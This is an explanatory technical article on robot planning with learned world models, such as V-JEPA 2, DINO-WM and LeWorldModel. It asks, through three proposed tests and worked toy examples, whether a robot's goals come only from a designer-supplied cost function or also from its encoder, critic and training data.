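# Separating learned world models from externally supplied cost functions in robot architectures

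## The parts of a planning robot and three tests of separation

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states, usually given the robot's actions. Such a model may predict that a cup will tip over if the arm pushes it, but the prediction gives the robot no reason to push or to hold still. Many designs therefore add a cost function, which assigns a number to a predicted or observed state, and the robot tries to minimize that number. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Engineers train the world model on recordings but supply the cost themselves, as a formula or as something simpler, such as a picture of the desired outcome.

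If a robot learns from data how the world works and gets its goals only from a small, separate module, an engineer can find out what the robot aims at by inspecting that module, and can change the aim by replacing it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that relies on a module of this kind, a hard-wired cost function. But a robot's goals could also come from the training data, from the way the robot represents what its cameras record, or from the procedure that picks its actions.

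### From sensor to motor

Sensors such as cameras and joint gauges produce an observation. A neural network called an encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, known as an embedding or latent representation. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), for example, reduced each 64-by-64-pixel colour frame of a driving game to 32 numbers. The world model takes the current embedding and a candidate action and predicts the next embedding. Many researchers count the encoder as part of the world model. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open software platform for this research, describes the two as the core components of a single thing. It is safer to examine them together when asking where goals come from.

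The cost function then scores the predicted states. Since the robot can only look a few steps ahead, some designs add a critic, a trained estimate of the total future cost or reward that will follow from a state. Either a planner or a policy chooses the action. A planner searches by trying out action sequences in the world model and picks the one with the lowest cost. A policy, also called an actor, is a learned rule that maps what the robot perceives to an action without searching.

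Planners usually run in a loop called model-predictive control. The robot plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, observes the result and plans again, so it corrects a gripper slip or a wrong prediction at the next step. Each decision requires many runs of the world model, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) names this computation as a major obstacle to using large models in real time. A policy is much faster, but training fixes what it treats as a good action, so a new goal generally requires retraining unless the policy takes the goal as an input.

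The planning problem fits on one line. Let $s_0$ be the embedding of the present observation, $P$ the world model, $c$ the cost function and $T$ the number of steps the planner looks ahead:

$$(a_0^*,\dots,a_{T-1}^*)=\arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s_{t+1}=P(s_t,a_t)$$

The planner chooses the action sequence that minimises the summed cost of the states the model predicts. Maes and colleagues let the cost depend on the actions too, which makes no difference here. In the formula, the model and the cost look completely separate, since $P$ appears only in the condition on the right and $c$ only in the sum. They are less cleanly separated in software. In the platform of Maes and colleagues, every planner requires the world-model object itself to provide a function called `get_cost`. This is a programming convenience and doesn't show how anyone trained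 the model, but it is a reason not to judge separation from a block diagram.

### A gripper on a rail

For example, a gripper on a rail starts at position 0 and can move by −1, 0 or +1 at each of two steps, which makes nine possible plans. The world model predicts that the new position is the old position plus the move. The cost is the squared distance between the final position and a target.

With the target at +2, the plan (+1, +1) ends on the target and has a cost of 0. If only the target in the cost function changes, to −2, the model still predicts that (+1, +1) ends at +2, but that plan now has a cost of (2 − (−2))² = 16. The opposite plan, (−1, −1), now has a cost of 0, so the gripper moves in the other direction.

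A different cost shows what a critic does. Suppose the target is at +5 and each step that ends anywhere else costs 1. The gripper cannot reach the target in two steps, so all nine plans now cost 2 and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. If a critic estimates the further cost at 2 from position +2 and at 6 from position −2, then (+1, +1) totals 4 and (−1, −1) totals 8. The planner now chooses right over left solely because of the critic's estimates. Relying on the critic in this way is harmless as long as its numbers actually estimate the supplied cost.

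### The three tests

"Separate" can mean several things, and a robot may be separate in one sense only. Three tests keep them apart.

- Separate training: no signal from the cost shapes the world model.
- Replaceable cost: a designer can exchange the cost without retraining the world model, and behaviour follows the new cost.
- Sole source of direction: nothing besides the supplied cost systematically steers behaviour towards an outcome.

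Anyone with the training code can check whether the world model and cost were trained separately. Testing whether the cost is replaceable takes an experiment like the one on the rail. That test also needs a qualification for robots with a critic or a policy. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, note that reward predictors, value functions (their word for critics) and policies are tied to the task, so a new goal may leave the world model intact but still require engineers to adapt those other parts. Such a system can pass, but replacing its cost takes more than changing one number.

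Training the world model separately makes the cost easier to replace but doesn't guarantee that it can be replaced, because the encoder may discard information that a new cost needs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder on images alone. It reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls of one game but failed to reproduce the road tiles in another, where the reward depended on visiting tiles. A cost based on counting tiles would probably have been hard to compute from that embedding. They suggest that training the encoder together with a model that predicts rewards might fix this, but the encoder might then need retraining for each new task.

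Sole source of direction is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is a claim about everything outside the cost. A speed limit on the motors does not violate it, because the limit favours no particular destination, but a critic with its own training history does. Suppose the gripper's target is −2, and its engineers add a critic trained on old recordings in which the gripper nearly always finished at +2. The critic adds a penalty equal to half the squared distance from +2.

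| Final position | Supplied cost | Critic's charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| +1 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| +2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

No signal from the cost shaped the world model, so training was separate. When the designer moved the target from +2 to −2, the gripper changed direction without retraining, so the cost was replaceable, at least in the sense that behaviour responds to it. But because of the old recordings, the gripper stops at −1, one step short of the new target.

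*Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) describes a real system with this structure. It simulates pedestrians, not robots, but the construction carries over. Its encoder learns by predicting the paths of real pedestrians and then stays frozen. A critic trained from recorded behaviour scores the simulated futures, and at run time the planner adds the user's cost to the critic's score. Users can replace their cost freely, but the recorded behaviour still influences the result through the critic. This influence is deliberate, since the system is meant to generate crowds that behave like real ones.

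The more troublesome case has no critic. Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied DotWall, a simulated task in which a ball must reach a goal, sometimes through a doorway in a wall. They froze an encoder that others had pretrained on images, trained a world model on top of it, and froze that too. The goal was a picture, and the cost was the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the predicted outcome and the goal picture. Anyone can change the picture, but the planner succeeded in only 27 of 50 trials, and in 6 of 25 when the ball started in the other room. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, its embedding can be close to the goal's even though the route is long. When the researchers added a small trained adapter that changed only how the planner compared embeddings, success rose to 49 of 50 with the same encoder and world model.

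The image data used to pretrain the encoder helped determine which side of the wall the planner preferred, whether or not we count the encoder as part of the cost. If we say that the ball followed the supplied cost, which was only embedding distance, then the encoder is part of that cost, and the goal is no longer in a module that the designer wrote.

A crude check for stray direction is to set the cost to zero everywhere and watch where the robot goes. On the rail, with no critic, all nine plans tie. If the program lists (−1, −1) first and keeps the first of several equal plans, the gripper will drift left on every run because of the planner. With the critic from the table, it will go to +2 instead. The check would miss the pull in DotWall, which enters through the measure that the cost uses, so setting the cost to zero removes it too.

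### Where the split came from

The idea of a model that one can consult before acting is usually traced to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik supposed that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions, tries out alternatives there and can "conclude which is the best of them". One of his examples of a working model was Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations much as the tide does. The device predicts water levels without ranking them as better or worse. Craik wrote little in that chapter about what makes one alternative the best, beyond linking the growth of this modelling power to its value for survival. Optimal control theory used a cost to define "best" precisely. Its central technique, Richard Bellman's dynamic programming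 (1957), computes the best behaviour from a complete model of the task. Maes and colleagues date the use of predictive models for decisions to control theory in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers built most of the models by hand as equations or simulators. These hand-built models were not trained, so a cost could not enter them through training.

When a robot's world model is learned, its separation from the cost function has to be checked. *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks* (Sutton and Pinette, 1985) is an early and clean case of training the model separately. Sutton and Pinette let a small network explore a simulated maze without reward, and introduced a reward only afterwards. A learner that could use the network's model then solved the maze much faster than one without the exploration period. They took the design from "latent learning" experiments, which had shown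 that animals learn their surroundings even without reward or punishment.

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 separated the world model from the reward less cleanly. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes separate learning processes for the policy, the world model and the evaluation function (a critic). In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with 100 simulated steps for every real one, the program generally found the best path by its fourth trip. But the world model was designed to mimic everything the real world returned, so it learned the reward along with the maze. Jürgen Schmidhuber's system from the same year paired a controller with a recurrent world model, which was also trained to predict all of the controller's inputs, including reward signals, according to *On Learning to Think* (2015).

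One version of Dyna also had a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. Only this version found a shortcut that Sutton opened after 3,000 steps. Until then, it collected slightly less reward than the version without the bonus, because it kept using moves to re-explore. Sutton wrote the bonus himself, so it is part of what the designer supplied rather than a stray source of direction, but someone who looked only at the task reward would have misread some of the program's moves.

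Ha and Schmidhuber's paper applied the scheme to raw video-game images and is an unusually clear case of separate training. For the driving game, they recorded 10,000 runs of random actions, then trained an encoder to turn the frames into embeddings and a recurrent network to predict the next embedding. These two parts had about 4.8 million parameters and were trained without the reward. Only the controller, a policy with 867 parameters, learned from the reward. It averaged 906 points over 100 random trials, above the 900 that the game's makers count as solved. It averaged 632 when it received only the embedding, without the recurrent network's internal state. The researchers did not test whether the cost could be replaced, since they trained a new world model for each game.

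The model and the reward are less clearly separated in their other game, a version of *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs. The reward was survival time, and because the controller was to train entirely inside the model's simulation, the model had to predict when the player would die. It was therefore trained on the event that ends the reward, though not on reward values. Later systems also changed the division between parts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Dreamer agents merge the vision and memory parts into one jointly trained component. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber outlined a training loop in which the model also predicts the reward and the controller's next action, and they expected the model to absorb skills such as walking from the controller. A world model trained that way would still carry traces of the old reward into later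 tasks, even if a designer gave it a different cost function.

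## Training a world model without a goal: V-JEPA 2 and its robot experiments

Ha and Schmidhuber needed a reward to train their policy in the driving game, but *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses none. The team, which included LeCun, trained an encoder on internet video, then a world model on recordings of a robot arm, and finally used a planner to move real arms towards the state shown in a goal image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the embedding of missing or future input instead of its pixels. Among systems that have controlled a physical robot, V-JEPA 2 is one of the clearest examples of training a world model separately from the cost function.

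### Filling in hidden video

The first stage involves no robot. The training data are over a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. The training program cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, removes some of them, and trains two networks together. The encoder $E_\theta$ turns the remaining video $x$ into embeddings, and a predictor $P_\phi$ estimates the embeddings of the missing blocks:

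$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\ \big\|P_\phi(\Delta_y,E_\theta(x))-\mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\big\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the complete clip and $\Delta_y$ marks where the missing blocks were. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. The lists (3, 1) and (1, 2), for example, are 2 + 1 = 3 apart. Only the missing blocks count towards the loss.

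Because the targets are embeddings, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. But it could also produce the same embedding for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the embeddings would be useless, a problem known as representation collapse.

Two devices in the formula make collapse unlikely, although a collapsed encoder would still have a loss of zero. The first is the stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which makes training treat the target as fixed, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The second is a separate copy of the encoder that produces the target, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's weights. After each training step, the copy keeps 99.925% of its old weights and takes 0.075% from the main encoder, so the targets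 change slowly.

This stage uses no cost or reward, but people did choose the videos. Assran and colleagues split the footage from the largest source into 316 million scenes and sorted them into 1.5 million clusters. They kept the roughly 210,000 clusters that matched at least one video from four datasets of human activity, such as cooking or handling objects. So the encoder's training data lean towards footage of people doing things.

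### Adding the robot's actions

After the first stage, the system can fill gaps in a video but cannot predict what moving the arm would change. For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters, creating V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"). They trained it on about 23,000 recordings, just under 62 hours in total, from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka arm by remote control. They included both failed and successful attempts and used no information about the task, any reward or whether the attempt had worked.

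Each training clip has 16 frames, four per second. Seven numbers describe the arm in every frame: three for the position of the gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these seven numbers from one frame to the next. If $z_k$ is the embedding of frame $k$, $\hat z_k$ its predicted embedding, $s_k$ the state of the arm and $a_k$ the action, training minimises the sum of two losses:

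$$\mathcal L_{\text{teacher-forcing}}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\|_1,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rollout}}=\|P_\phi(a_{1:2};s_1,z_1)-z_3\|_1$$

In the teacher-forcing loss, the predictor receives the true embeddings up to frame $k$ and predicts the next one. In the rollout loss, it starts from the first frame, predicts the second, and uses that prediction as input to predict the third. A planner needs the model to predict from its own predictions because it has no true future frames. Neither loss ranks outcomes, so a clip in which the gripper drops a cup counts the same as one in which it puts the cup down neatly.

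### From a goal picture to an action

The goal enters only after training, as a picture with the embedding $z_g$. As in DotWall, the cost compares embeddings. Assran and colleagues call it an energy and use the L1 distance between $z_g$ and the embedding that the world model predicts for the end of the plan:

$$\mathcal E(a_{1:T})=\|P(a_{1:T};s_k,z_k)-z_g\|_1$$

To find actions that make this number small, the planner uses the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

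1. Start with a bell curve for each of the seven numbers in an action, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 800 actions at random from these curves, within a size limit.
3. Run the world model on every action and compute the cost of the predicted result.
4. Keep the 10 actions with the lowest cost, and set the curves to the mean and variance of those 10.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all, then return the final mean as the chosen action.

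The search restarted after every action, as is usual in model-predictive control. The planner looked only one step ahead, so it always chose the action whose predicted result was closest to the goal image.

Suppose the gripper on the rail from the first section can now move by any amount, the target lies 2 to its right, and the cost is the distance to the target after the move. The first round might draw the moves −2, −0.5, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.9, with costs of 4, 2.5, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.1. If the planner keeps the best two, the next round draws moves around a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the search closes in on 2. The search uses only the cost's value for each candidate, so an engineer can insert a different cost without changing the search.

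### Results in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with one uncalibrated camera and no further training. They ran ten trials per task in each lab. They compared the system with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot behaviour and takes a goal image as input. Others had trained Octo on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid. In one lab only, they also compared the system with Cosmos, a video generation model that they trained further on Droid and combined with the same search method.

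| Success rate | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

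V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in 5 of 20 trials but picked and placed it in 13 of 20, which is odd because the robot has to grasp the box before it can place it. The starting positions may have differed between the tasks, and with so few trials, chance could also have played a part. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the lead over Octo in handling the cup is too large to dismiss.

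The comparison with Cosmos is partly a comparison of speed. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action by searching 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, while Cosmos took 4 minutes with 80 per round. This is about 2 milliseconds per candidate for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. Cosmos might have done better with 800 candidates per round, but each action would then have taken 40 minutes.

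### What people still supplied

A single goal picture was enough for reaching, grasping and carrying. For pick-and-place, people supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in its final place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching automatically.

The planner needs the three pictures and the timetable because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose it had only the final picture, which shows the cup on the right with the gripper above it, while the real cup is still on the left. Moving the empty gripper to the right would immediately make the scene look more like the picture, whereas fetching the cup first would make it look less like it. The planner would therefore tend to go right without the cup. The pictures and timetable prevent this, but they also contain most of the plan.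 People decided that the robot should grasp, then carry, then release, and the planner only had to work out the movements in between.

People also limit the size of each action, because large movements are rare in the Droid recordings and the model predicts them poorly. This limit doesn't favour any destination. Assran and colleagues describe it as an L1 ball of radius 0.075 and give the largest possible displacement as about 13 cm. The 13 cm figure instead fits a cap of 7.5 cm along each of the three axes, with the largest movement along the diagonal.

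The camera needed more care because the robot's base is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the image which way is "forward". Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked and kept it for all tasks. They later found that the directions the model inferred were rotated by an angle that grew almost in proportion to the camera's position around the table. For movements of about 5 cm, the error averaged 1.6 cm.

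### Applying the three tests

V-JEPA 2-AC passes the test of separate training because its encoder and predictor received no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, and the goal pictures did not exist until both had finished training. The cost function still depends on the model, since it measures distance in the encoder's embedding space, using the same L1 distance as training.

Its cost function can also be replaced, within limits. The robot reached, grasped, carried and placed objects using the same weights and code, with only the goal pictures changed. But every goal was a picture of a tabletop, and a picture of the final state cannot specify an instruction such as "keep the cup upright on the way". Following that instruction would require another component to determine from the embeddings whether the cup is upright. Assran and colleagues list goals in ordinary language as future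 work.

It is much harder to say whether the supplied cost is the only source of direction. The zero-cost check from the first section suggests that it is. If every candidate has the same cost, the planner keeps ten arbitrary draws from a distribution centred on zero, so the arm would make small random movements with no preferred direction. The rotated axes do bend every movement to one side, but each new plan starts from the arm's actual position, and in the reaching tests the gripper still came within 4 cm of its goal. The camera error therefore affects the route far more than the destination. As in DotWall, though, the check would not detect a bias in the embedding distance itself.

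In the Droid recordings, people steered the arm to grasp, move and put down objects, but the world model does not directly learn those purposes. The predictor receives each action as an input and does not have to predict what the operator will do next, so the planner does not prefer an action merely because it is common in the data. A policy such as Octo does learn the operators' purposes directly, because it is trained on the same recordings to reproduce their actions.

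The operators' habits can still affect the robot's plans indirectly. The model is most accurate for the kind of movement that people made, so plans work best when they resemble human handling. Operators also usually close the gripper when it is well placed around an object, so a model trained on their recordings might predict a successful grasp where the real fingers would just miss. This is a conjecture, and one observation counts against a crude version of it, in which the model has learned that cups simply go wherever the arm goes. When Assran and colleagues ran the model on the same arm movements with the gripper closed and then open, it predicted that the cup would move with the closed gripper and stay put with the open one.

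### An older system with random data

One can avoid purposeful recordings by letting the robot move at random. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) had ten robot arms make a total of 50,000 attempts to push objects around in bins, with a program choosing each target position for the gripper at random. People still decided that the arms would push things and where the bins stood, but no operator was trying to move an object to a particular place.

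Their world model predicted future camera images pixel by pixel, and the goal was correspondingly concrete. A user marked a point on an object in the image and then the place where that point should go. To score an action, the planner used a by-product of the image prediction, an estimate of where each pixel would move next. If $\hat F_t$ stands for these estimated movements and $\mathbf P_t$ for the probabilities of where the marked point is, then

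$$\mathbf P_{t+1}=\hat F_t\odot\mathbf P_t$$

If the model predicts that a certain push has a 70% chance of moving the point one pixel to the right and a 30% chance of leaving it in place, then after two such pushes the point has a 49% chance of having moved two pixels, a 42% chance of having moved one and a 9% chance of not having moved. The planner looked for the actions most likely to bring the point to the marked place, using a search method from the same family as the one in V-JEPA 2-AC.

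The systems are alike on the first two tests but differ in how a person can read the goal. "Move this point there" means the same thing to the user and to anyone who inspects the program later, but it doesn't specify anything else, including whether the cup arrives upside down. A goal picture covers the whole scene, including the position of the arm, whether or not the user cares about it. How much each part of the scene affects the cost depends on the encoder.

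Pixel goals still depend on the learned model, which estimates the probability of success. The tasks were also simple, as Finn and Levine's robots pushed objects without grasping them. Random movements would rarely have produced a successful grasp to learn from, which may be why later systems went back to recordings of people.

### Robot experiments in 2026

Several later systems keep the frozen encoder, the predictor trained without reward and the goal picture. The most relevant change is that some no longer need a person to supply sub-goals on a timetable. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a world model trained on about 130 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, with a higher level of planning that produces the intermediate steps. Given only a picture of the final goal, a real Franka arm picked and placed objects and opened and closed drawers, tasks on which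 single-level planners failed.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, pursued the same aim mainly by enlarging the predictor. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, all using the same frozen encoder, an updated version of V-JEPA 2. On a real Franka arm with a single goal picture, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%, well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80% for pick-and-place. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that having three pictures helped V-JEPA 2-AC considerably.

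Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations that takes its instructions as text. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but never lifted an object when told only to lift it. They suspect it failed because the word "lift" is rare in Droid, where most recordings show pick-and-place. Their own model also learned partly from Droid, yet it was worst at pick-and-place and much better at lifting. If the operators' purposes had strongly influenced the planner, we would expect it to do better at pick-and-place than at lifting. This is weak evidence, since pick-and-place is also the hardest of the three tasks, but it fits the view that the operators' purposes shape a predictor less than they shape a policy.

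In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. All the models used the same encoder and cost function, so the difference came from the quality of their predictions. Someone who saw only the dropped objects might have inferred that the robot had been given a different goal. To make the goal image, people still had to run the arm through a fixed motion, place the object in the gripper by hand and take a picture.

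*Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) adds touch. The robot hand has sensors in its fingertips, and the world model predicts both camera images and touch readings. The goal is still a picture, so touch can improve the predictions but is not part of the cost. With vision alone, the planned hand position was consistently slightly above the object or cloth, because contact and near-contact look almost the same on camera, and the robot pushed or wiped without making contact. With touch, success rose by 35% in reaching for an object and pushing it, and by 31% in wiping with a cloth. Each task had only five trials, too few to produce these differences in percentage points if each trial were scored as pass or fail. The figures are presumably relative gains or include partial credit.

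The hovering hand makes it difficult to judge whether the supplied cost alone directed the robot, because an error in the world model repeatedly brought the hand to the same wrong place. This seems to be a failure to reach the supplied goal rather than a goal of the model's own. The planner was minimising the supplied cost throughout, and better predictions stopped the hovering without any change to the goal.

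Higuera and colleagues also found that, although a designer can change the goal picture at any time, a goal far from the training data may still require more training. They had trained their model on 124 remote-controlled demonstrations of eight tasks and tested its planning on the same kinds of tasks. For a new task, putting a plate into a dish rack, the robot reached a success rate of 77% after they continued training with 20 additional demonstrations.

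*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme from robot arms to driving, using recorded scenes and no physical car. The goal was the image that the car's camera took a little later, and the planner chose from a fixed list of 256 driving paths. A car on the road has no image of its own future, so this tests the world model and is not yet a way to drive. The chosen path ended on average 4 metres from a goal 20 metres away. On the benchmark's scale for driving quality, the system scored 84.1 without the safety terms and 67.3 with them. Zhu and colleagues point out that the planner does not explicitly optimise for safety. Its cost measures only the distance between two embeddings, so safety would have to be added to the cost.

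## How a learned representation changes the goal a designer supplies

A goal picture shows where the robot should end up, but most of the outcomes a planner compares miss the goal, and the picture does not rank those. The ranking comes from the distance between embeddings. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used a plain version of this cost:

$$\mathcal C=\|\hat z_T-z_g\|^2$$

Here $\hat z_T$ is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal picture. V-JEPA 2-AC's energy differs mainly in summing absolute rather than squared differences. DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, which others trained on a large collection of images and which stays frozen. So the designer chooses a picture and a formula, and DINOv2's training determines which scenes count as similar.

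Suppose the goal picture shows a cup at position 3 on a table without shadows. Plan A puts the cup at 3 but leaves the arm's shadow on the table. Plan B leaves the cup at 1, with no shadow. If an encoder outputs the cup's position and a 1 for a shadow, plan A's squared distance from the goal is 1 and plan B's is 4, so the planner picks A. If another encoder outputs a 3 for a shadow, plan A's squared distance is 9 and plan B's is still 4, so the planner picks B. Both encoders' outputs contain the same information, and a world model could predict the scene equally well with either.

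Zhou and colleagues kept the task out of DINO-WM's world model by training it without rewards or task descriptions. But the example shows that a world model trained this way can still use an encoder that favours some outcomes over others.

### The wrong side of the wall

In DotWall, the simulated task with a ball, a wall and a doorway, the encoder is I-JEPA, a JEPA trained on still images. It divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers, all of which count equally in the cost.

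A planner can fail because the world model predicts badly or because the cost ranks outcomes badly. To examine the cost alone, Mylonas and Spyropoulos rendered a picture of the ball at every permitted position and compared its embedding directly with the goal picture's. Near the goal, the cost was often a good guide. Farther away, it could be lower for a position just across the wall than for one on the way to the doorway. DINOv2 had the same weakness, but the better encoder varied from goal to goal. Swapping one ready-made encoder for another can therefore change how the planner ranks outcomes, even with the same goal picture.

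The ball gets stuck because the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose the cost is 0.4 beside the wall, rises to 0.6 and then 0.7 on the way to the doorway, and falls to 0.3 on the other side. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds only higher costs, so it keeps the ball where it is. With the raw I-JEPA distance, the ball reached the goal in 4 of the 23 trials in which the wall blocked the straight path.

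Better predictions alone would not solve this. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, the limit of its lookahead, but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar conclude that the planner should look ahead all the way to the target. That makes the search larger and lets prediction errors build up, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos changed the cost function instead.

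### Training the cost on successful trips

Their adapter is a small network that transforms each patch's embedding, but only for the comparison with the goal. At first it changes nothing, so planning starts with the raw distance. Training then relies on a simple assumption: on a trip that reached the goal, later pictures are usually closer to success than earlier ones. If $e$ is an earlier picture, $l$ a later one, $g$ the goal picture and $c_\theta$ the adapted cost, the ranking loss is

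$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\;m+c_\theta(l,g)-c_\theta(e,g)\}$$

The margin $m$ is the amount by which the later picture's cost should be lower than the earlier one's, at least. With a margin of 0.1, an earlier cost of 0.50 and a later cost of 0.45 give a loss of 0.05, and training pushes the two costs further apart. If the later cost is 0.30, the loss is zero and the pair has no effect on training. The loss does not use the length of the shortest route. The researchers could have computed that length in DotWall, but it would be hard to define for a task such as arranging blocks into a shape.

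The method learns from successful trips, but the raw cost produces few of them from far away. Training therefore began with starting positions in a small square around each goal, where the raw cost works. After three rounds of collecting trips and fitting the adapter, the square grew, and the improved cost guided the next trips. Over eight squares and 12 goals, this produced 6,121 trips, of which 5,721 succeeded. The researchers cut out loops in which the ball returned to a place it had already visited. They also used failed trips, ranking pictures higher if they resembled pictures from successful trips.

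They then tested both costs on ten new goals, with the same encoder, world model and starting positions. PointMaze is a U-shaped maze in which the ball may have to go around a central wall.

| Trials that reached the goal | Raw distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| DotWall, same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| DotWall, straight path blocked | 4 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
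| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The adapter also improved the cost's rankings in floor plans it had not seen. The researchers moved the wall and doorway to four new layouts and tested whether the cost correctly ordered pairs of positions by walking distance. For positions across the wall from the goal, the raw cost ordered 48.5% of pairs correctly, which is about chance, while the adapted cost ordered 77.1% correctly. They did not run the planner in these layouts, so it is not yet known whether the better rankings lead to better routes.

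After the repair, the planner minimises a number that depends on the goal picture, the distance formula, and the weights of I-JEPA and the adapter. The designer directly supplied only the picture and the formula. The designer's wishes also influenced the adapter, because a program had to report whether the ball had arrived. But what counts as progress on the way is now learned, so the adapter in effect turns the distance into a rough critic.

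The world model still passes the test of separate training, since its weights never changed. The ten new goals show that the cost can also be replaced for goals of the same kind, but a goal such as "cross the room without touching the wall" would need a new success signal and probably a new adapter. The repair has mixed effects on the cost's role as the sole source of direction. It removes most of the pull towards the wrong side of the wall, so the ball's movement matches the designer's intention better. But an engineer who wants to know what goal the ball is being steered towards now has to examine two trained networks as well as a picture.

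Other repairs use learning in different parts of the system. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses an explicitly learned critic and found that most planners then did almost equally well in a similar two-room task, despite very different search methods. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) changes the world model's training so that distance in its embedding space reflects what the robot can reach, which improved four of five comparisons. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) trains nothing further. It links recorded pictures whose embeddings are close together and uses the length of the shortest chain of links as the cost. The recordings still shape this cost, because a chain can pass only through recorded places.

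### An encoder trained on the task's own recordings

One might blame the encoder's origin, since neither I-JEPA nor DINOv2 was built for moving balls through doorways. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together on recordings from the environment in which the planner would later act. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

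The first loss term is the error in predicting the next embedding. The second prevents collapse by projecting the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalising projections whose distribution departs from a bell curve. Training uses no reward, and the planner uses the same squared distance as DINO-WM. The system did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position but worse in Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that an environment this simple varies too little for its embeddings to match the bell curve.

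In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) measured the distance between embeddings in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, but only 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. The planner could therefore lower its cost by moving away from a goal that was already far away. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they started.

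The embedding did contain the agent's position. A linear formula fitted to 350 examples recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When Singh left the model unchanged and made the planner compare recovered positions, success at distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Success reached 98% with a cost trained on the number of frames between two recorded images, although this cost was a less accurate guide to straight-line distance. For positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, whereas the raw embedding distance was 4% lower.

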